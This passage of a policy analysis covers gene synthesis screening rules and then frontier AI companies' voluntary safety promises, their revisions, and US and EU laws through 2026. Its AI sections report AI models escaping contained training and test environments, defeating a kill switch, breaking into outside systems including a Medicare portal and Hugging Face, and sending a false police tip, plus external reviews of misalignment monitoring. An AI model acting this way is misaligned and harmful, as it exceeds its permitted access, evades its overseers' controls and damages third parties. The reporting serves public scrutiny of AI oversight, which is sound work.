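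| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Status |
|---|---|---|
| HHS guidance, 2023 | Nobody | Current, but the 2026 policy will replace parts of it |
| OSTP framework, 2024 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| US national policy, 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Issued, with full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Private companies too, under the Senate bill | Before Congress |
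| California statute, 2022 | The state's public universities | In force |
| New York and California bills, 2025 and 2026 | Companies | Proposed |
| UK guidance, 2024 | Nobody | Current |
| EU Biotech Act | All suppliers in the EU | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand Gene Technology Bill | Private companies | Stalled |

China and India have no national screening policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins. Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, nevertheless belong to the IGSC and attest that they screen. The American funding condition may matter more to these companies than any Chinese rule, because it determines whether they can sell to federally funded laboratories.

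### Why companies that screen want a law

Several companies that already screen want Congress to make screening mandatory. Twist and Ginkgo, two American biotechnology companies, have endorsed screening bills. In June 2026 an open letter called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter*, 2026). Leaders of American synthetic DNA companies signed it, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

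Companies that screen stand to gain from a law that makes their competitors screen too, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an order costs $90 to make and sells for $100, and screening adds $6 to the cost. A company that screens earns $4 on the order, and one that doesn't earns $10. The second company can cut its price to $95 and still earn $5, but the first would lose $1 at that price. To avoid that loss, it must stop screening, give up customers, or find buyers who will pay extra for a safeguard that doesn't help their own research.

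If a law binds both companies, each has a cost of $96 and neither can sell at $95 for long. The careful company still pays for screening, but its rival can no longer profit from free riding. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* makes this case for a mandate and argues that Congress would mostly be codifying what responsible companies already do. The White House policy also acknowledges that such companies have had to compete with others that skip safeguards.

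A funding condition solves only part of this problem. Suppose 60 of every 100 customers have federal grants. The company that doesn't screen loses those 60 but can still offer the other 40 a price of $95. According to NTI, a supplier that serves both groups doesn't have to screen its private customers. The careful company could compete for the 40 by screening only the 60. It might not, because running two systems is awkward and a scandal would hurt its reputation, but the condition gives it a reason to screen less than it does now. Companies that depend on grant recipients and also sell to private buyers should find a general law especially attractive.

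Screening also costs large companies less per order. If software and expert staff cost $300,000 a year, a company with 50,000 orders pays $6 per order, and one with 2,000 pays $150. This helps explain why small companies screen less consistently, and it gives big ones a second, more self-interested reason to want a mandate. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest suppliers. Two nonprofit projects already offer free screening software, which would reduce the difference, but a small company would still need someone to review flagged orders.

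This motive is simpler than DuPont's. The DNA companies want their rivals to bear the same cost, whereas DuPont stood to gain from a ban that would create a market for a substitute. It is hard to say how much cost matters to the DNA companies compared with real concern about misuse. It does explain why they would ask for a rule that covers the whole market, since a company worried only about its own liability could keep screening without one. But the 2006 consortium wanted regulation before its members had agreed on a code, so the cost of following the code cannot be the whole explanation.

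### A standard instead of a treaty

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that no binding global standard requires all suppliers to screen in the same way. The need for one is stronger than it was for recombinant DNA in 1975, when each country could make its own laboratories safer. Synthetic DNA can be sent by post, so a strict rule in one country does little if customers can order from another.

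There is no treaty partly because so few countries have a law for it to build on. American suppliers, like the biotechnology companies of the 1970s, have no general legal duty that they would want foreign competitors to share. That could change if Congress passed a law covering exports, because American companies would then have to screen foreign customers, while overseas rivals could serve them without checks.

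Diplomacy is also difficult. Mehta and Hopkins write that distrust between the United States and China discourages the sharing of information about suspicious customers, and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have struggled even to agree on what to discuss about verification. A treaty would also need a way to keep its list of dangerous sequences current. The Rotterdam Convention is a discouraging model because a few countries can keep a chemical off its list. A detailed public list might also help wrongdoers, so one free screening system encrypts its database.

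Mehta and Hopkins expect American buying power to achieve much of what a treaty would. Buyers in the United States purchase 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers that want their business would have to screen. They suggest that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That probably overstates the gain in safety, because the people most likely to misuse DNA would look for a supplier that the rules don't reach.

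The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a standard for synthetic DNA, ISO 20688-2, that includes basic requirements for screening. Companies follow ISO standards voluntarily unless a law or a customer requires them to. But a shared standard could let a supplier use one certificate in several countries, and governments could refer to the standard in their laws without negotiating a treaty. For this reason, Mehta and Hopkins recommend that American purchasing rules build on it.

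An ISO standard cannot make an unwilling company screen, and it provides no penalty if a certified company stops. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* also finds that gaps in existing guidelines and standards lead companies to assess risks inconsistently. Certification may change little if auditors check only procedures, as the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests. NIST plans to test whether screening systems detect sequences of concern. A foreign government would learn much more about a supplier from an ISO certificate that required the same kind of test than from one that only confirmed the supplier had a screening procedure.

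## What have frontier AI companies promised, and have they kept their promises?

Most promises by frontier AI companies concern work that outsiders cannot see, such as how a company tests a model before release or who can copy it. The public usually has to rely on the company to report whether it has kept these promises. By contrast, a regulator can test gene synthesis software directly by giving it a dangerous sequence and seeing whether it raises an alarm.

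AI companies have made four main sets of promises since 2023. All are voluntary, so a company that breaks one may damage its reputation but will not pay a fine.

| Promise | Who made it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in July; Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI in September; Apple in July 2024 | Nobody |
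| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI; four more companies later | Nobody |
| Safety frameworks, from 2023 | Each company separately | The company, sometimes with a reviewer it has chosen |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board |

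### Promises to governments in 2023 and 2024

In the White House commitments of 2023, the companies promised to:

- attack their own models to look for dangerous abilities, and have outsiders do the same, a practice called red-teaming;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy;
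- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

According to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, so that the promises would also cover new models from companies behind the frontier.

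The Seoul commitments were more specific. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define how much risk of severe harm would be intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own limit. In 2025, when 20 companies had signed, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

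The Seoul promise partly described what the leading companies already did. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) published an account of how it had kept its earlier promises. Its main example was a safety framework from December 2023, five months before Seoul, and Anthropic's framework was even older. The commitments may have made more difference to companies that had no framework, but about eight of the signatories had still not published one.

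### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company passed a test only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 cases. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

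The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed the commitments (White House, 2024) only five months before the scoring ended. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies about 40%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven gave no evidence of doing so, and the average score was 17%. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none scored more than two-thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

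These scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company that guards its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. Some of the low scorers also develop few models of their own. But the scoring was generous in places. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the tests on labelling them, and Meta passed the test on protecting children even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

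The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored higher than the eight that followed, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because their existing practices were closer to the commitments. The best evidence of a change is that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, since the institute did not exist when they made the promises. But they might have signed those agreements without having made the promises.

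### Safety frameworks and their revisions

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous ability. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions, but no outsider has a vote.

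The same revision allowed OpenAI to relax its rules if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company wrote in its announcement that in that case "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, say publicly what it was doing, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm.

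In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a larger promise, made in its original policy of September 2023, to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the company instead promised to delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued. It also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.

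Both companies were describing free riding, which no promise by a single company can prevent. The argument is reasonable, but it means the promise to stop was weakest in the situation where it mattered most, a race between several companies to build dangerous models.

Anthropic's revision was stricter in another way, by requiring the company to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists further changes to the policy, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons. Replacing a vague threshold can be an improvement, but Anthropic both sets the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them, so outsiders have reason to examine any change closely.

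Law has also begun to affect these documents. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European rules. It kept its older framework, which it says goes beyond the law in some respects.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's name for AI in general. Companies that train and release frontier models should have four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains:

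1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
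4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. According to the text, governments might eventually turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them regardless. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

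Supporters and sceptics disagreed about how much the accord achieved. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions unanswered.

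The accord had no deadlines at first. Within a week Trump announced a task force under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. On December 3 its members met the companies and set dates, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*:

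- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by January 31 to review compliance.

The White House named SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, in place of xAI.

These deadlines are much tighter than the chemical industry's. Its safety code existed for sixteen years before members had to obtain outside certification, whereas the AI companies gave themselves three months to hire an auditor. The auditor must also assess whether the controls work, not just whether they exist. However, under the four layers, the auditor reports to the board, not to the public or the government. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which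 might help if a company lied about its compliance, but not if it openly left the accord.

A newer pledge is broader and vaguer. In early December, companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "human-centred" AI that followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them.

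### The pauses of 2026

Several companies gave something up in 2026. Anthropic at first limited Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of partners, such as large technology companies and banks. In June it added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). A general release would presumably have earned the company more.

OpenAI slowed its work twice. The first time followed a cybersecurity test in which its models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Around the same time, OpenAI found early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI gave both reasons on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, and Axios reported that the company was pausing some training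 for two weeks.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had become the first model to reach the Critical threshold, the most serious level in the company's safety framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards as a result and later released the model. The framework therefore had some effect, but OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were good enough.

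The second pause came about a month later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that on September 20 an internal research model found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and escaped from a restricted training environment. According to the headline, the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1.

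During the pause, the company published OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called full safety cases, meaning structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". By November 18 it had firmer rules, which it set out in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*:

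- Frontier training runs have no live internet access.
- OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers that contain models in training.
- A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

OpenAI stopped its most valuable work for eleven days without an order from any court or agency, despite having demanding investors and close rivals. That is real self-restraint, and the new rules deal directly with what went wrong. The pause resembles the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, but that moratorium began before anything had gone wrong, included all the laboratories in the field, and lasted about seven months. OpenAI stopped alone, after its controls had failed, and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

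Fear of a law may also have played a part. Public concern about AI was rising, and the company was about to sign the accord at the White House. OpenAI has since asked for binding rules. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for governments to require stronger security from all frontier developers.

### Incidents that came to light late

In 2023 the companies had promised to share information about risks, but not how quickly. In 2026 this proved a serious gap.

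On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told, wrongly, that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

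Anthropic deserves credit for the size of this search and for publishing its own mistake. Outsiders could hardly have found the fourth case. But the company took about seven months to notice it, and did so only because an outside evaluator was about to look at the records. In October Anthropic reported less serious cases, including a false tip that a Claude model had sent to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

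In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Because of OpenAI's delay, the Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

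It is hard to say whether these delays broke a promise, because a company that reports an incident after three months has still shared the information. Several US states have now set legal deadlines for reporting serious incidents, so companies can no longer defend late reports there on those grounds.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies, so voluntary commitments depend heavily on employees who are willing to object. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

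OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

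Both accounts could be partly true. A company that holds dangerous models needs rules about confidential information, and a researcher can break them with good intentions. Outsiders cannot judge whether the punishment was fair without the investigation's evidence. Whoever was right, an employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs after a dispute about contact with an evaluator may say less to the next evaluator. The 2023 commitments included a promise to empower trust and safety teams. OpenAI was one of 14 companies that failed Wang and colleagues' test of that promise, though the test covered only what companies had published by 2024.

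### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on any company's conduct in 2026 comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that this risk was probably low in July. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

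Anthropic could have vetoed this review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. This is to Anthropic's credit, but readers could rely on the review only because the company made that choice.

METR had much more access to internal data for its second review, which examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could make models dangerous faster than safeguards improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

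This time Anthropic used its right to remove information. In a related assessment published the same day, METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, since publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous, but the redactions also leave readers unable to check METR's conclusion.

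Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing suggests that METR's review may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had been discussing the evidence with METR and might have reached the same view without the review.

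Critics doubt that such reviews can restrain a company. In September Amodei promised to give evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has. METR acknowledges the social ties and shares a research centre with some AI company employees.

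METR's findings weaken the charge that it is too friendly to criticise Anthropic. The stronger objection is that METR has little power over the company. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could do little except tell the public, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when they become inconvenient. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes a similar view of the company as a whole, crediting it with bold and sometimes costly decisions and a relatively strong safety culture, but judging that culture inadequate for the danger.

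## Have AI companies' promises been turned into law?

Since January 1, 2026, California has been able to fine a large AI company that breaks its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027, and the European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act. These laws took much of their content from what leading developers were already doing voluntarily. Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2026, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* reported that technology executives were asking for rules and that the federal government was in no hurry to act.

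### From company policy to statute

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains. In its analysis of the final bill, the California Legislature (2025) lists the central duty first: these companies must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework has to describe:

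- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the company tests for them;
- the safeguards it applies in response;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it uses outside assessors, and who inside the company makes sure that staff follow the framework;
- when it revises the document.

The leading companies' frameworks already covered nearly all of this. SB 53 also requires a public report with each new model, much as the companies promised the White House in 2023.

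The statute codifies an existing industry practice. In its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but wrote that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

Some of SB 53's content reached the bill through independent experts. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and asked a working group of researchers for advice. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, changed SB 53 to match the group's June 2025 report. Companies had invented the capability thresholds, but according to a California Assembly analysis, a committee added them to the bill because the group had recommended them in its report.

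New York then copied California. Its legislature had passed a differently worded Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's statement of intent almost word for word.

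In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The details are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission and published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code must write a safety framework, with levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the act. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging in Europe and the US states on laws that require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks.

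US legislators did not codify the boldest promise companies made at Seoul, which was to hold back any model whose risks exceeded the company's own limit. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it weighs risks before releasing a model, but not to commit to holding a model back. The European code comes closer, because a company that has signed it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has written in advance, although the company still chooses most of those criteria.

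### What the laws added

The table shows the main duties that companies had not already accepted in their frameworks.

| Law | In force | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents "without undue delay"; fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
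| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a supervisory office; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The reporting deadlines fill a gap in the promises of 2023. But California's deadline runs only from when a company discovers an incident, so it would not have helped with the unauthorised access that Anthropic took about seven months to notice in its own records. The law also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, mostly as one involving death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a company could still leave many smaller failures unreported.

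Fines in Europe and California differ far more than deadlines do. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe. A $1 million fine in California would hardly affect its budget, though a lawsuit by the state's attorney general might hurt its reputation.

California law bars AI companies from retaliating against staff who report catastrophic risks and requires companies to maintain an anonymous channel for such reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The 2023 promise to empower safety teams gave employees nothing they could enforce in court. New York's final act contains no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

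Audit requirements took the longest to become law. California's bill would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that clause. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. According to the California Assembly's analysis, both changes were meant to answer the bill's opponents, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups. New York also dropped its audit requirement. Illinois became the first state to require audits, in a law its governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

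Two months later, six leading companies promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors. By then a federal bill also called for independent audits. The law, or the prospect of it, probably influenced this promise.

### Enforcing a company's own policy

SB 53 mostly requires each company to follow its own policy, rather than setting a standard that every company must meet. A company decides which abilities count as dangerous and which safeguards are enough, and the state can fine it for not doing what it wrote. If the company makes a material change to its policy, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why it made the change.

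If the law requires companies only to keep their own promises, a company that promises to test a model every month but tests it every two months breaks the law. A company that promises one test a year and carries it out complies, although it tests one-sixth as often.

A law of this kind gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less in the framework. This may be why OpenAI published a separate framework for legal compliance while keeping its more ambitious one. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. This would not have violated SB 53 as long as Anthropic published the change and its reasons in time.

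The approach still has considerable advantages for a technology that changes every few months. Legislators do not have to know which safeguards work, and companies can change their methods without waiting for a new statute. Published policies also let researchers compare companies and let customers ask a company why its policy is weaker than a rival's.

California and New York both considered setting a standard before passing laws that mostly enforce the safety policies companies choose to write. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps to prevent others from misusing their models, with larger penalties than the law that passed, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Newsom vetoed it. New York's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to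 $10 million for a first violation. Hochul negotiated the ban out.

New York may go further than California. According to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can issue rules. California's technology department can only recommend changes to definitions, which only the legislature can adopt.

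### The executive order of June 2026

In Washington, companies' objections weakened even a voluntary scheme. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the Trump administration changed course after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Until then, officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and trying to block state laws. The White House then drafted an executive order that would let the government examine the most advanced models before their release.

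An early outline of President Trump's executive order on AI asked companies for 90 days of access, but the order he signed on June 2 asks for 30. Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony on May 21. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the White House dropped the previous version after industry complained of overregulation. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) adds that it was not immediately clear how much the signed order differed from the one Trump refused to sign in May, so the 90-day figure may come from an earlier stage of drafting.

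The episode is good evidence of lobbying but weaker evidence of companies forestalling binding controls. Participation under the order is voluntary, so cutting the period from 90 days to 30 removed no legal duty. A clause that forbids federal agencies to require a licence or advance approval for AI products matters more for binding controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, although, according to CSIS, OpenAI had openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023.

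### The day of the accord

The events of September 29, 2026, look at first like a clear case of a voluntary accord forestalling legislation. Trump and six companies signed their accord on AI safety that day. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also asked the Senate that day to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Warner's office confirmed that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

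Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable technical standards. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

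Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that he wanted a role for independent judges, and that a federal law must also deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He did not argue that the companies' promises had made the bill unnecessary. He was working on another bill with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar.

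The timing also weakens the case against the accord, since Warner's request would almost certainly have failed even without it. Early that morning, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that negotiations on a joint bill had already stalled. Two weeks earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Congress lacked consensus and the president opposed regulation.

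But Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, did use the companies' promises in place of a law. He had lunch with the executives and Trump at the White House. When reporters asked him about legislation, he did not commit to any, and instead praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of internal and external review. When asked why technology leaders should regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." The House had already been slow to act on AI bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by September 17.

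The accord may therefore have given reluctant leaders a better excuse for a delay they already wanted, though it is hard to say how much it lengthened that delay. It also failed to satisfy supporters of regulation. Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked whether companies approaching the largest share sales in history would restrain themselves at the expense of their shareholders. Two weeks earlier, ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups had written to Senate leaders that voluntary agreements were progress but would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

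### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court.

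Outside evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The evaluators would have to register but would not need a licence. The company under review could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

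The draft also contained a federal override that would have displaced some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects of the new laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) had reported in June that the company asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Critics thought the draft fell well short of that standard.

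Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's bill would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model and could prevent stronger regulation later. A weak law, like a voluntary measure, can discourage a campaign for a better law. Anthropic's record of self-restraint may also have made its proposal more persuasive to legislators than the same text from a company with a worse reputation.

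Anthropic replied that the override was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said officials had wanted to see what its policy proposals would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped Congress would pass. Mowshowitz (2026) was unconvinced, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators treat a circulated bill as a request, so they learn what a company would accept even from an incomplete draft. On December 7, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

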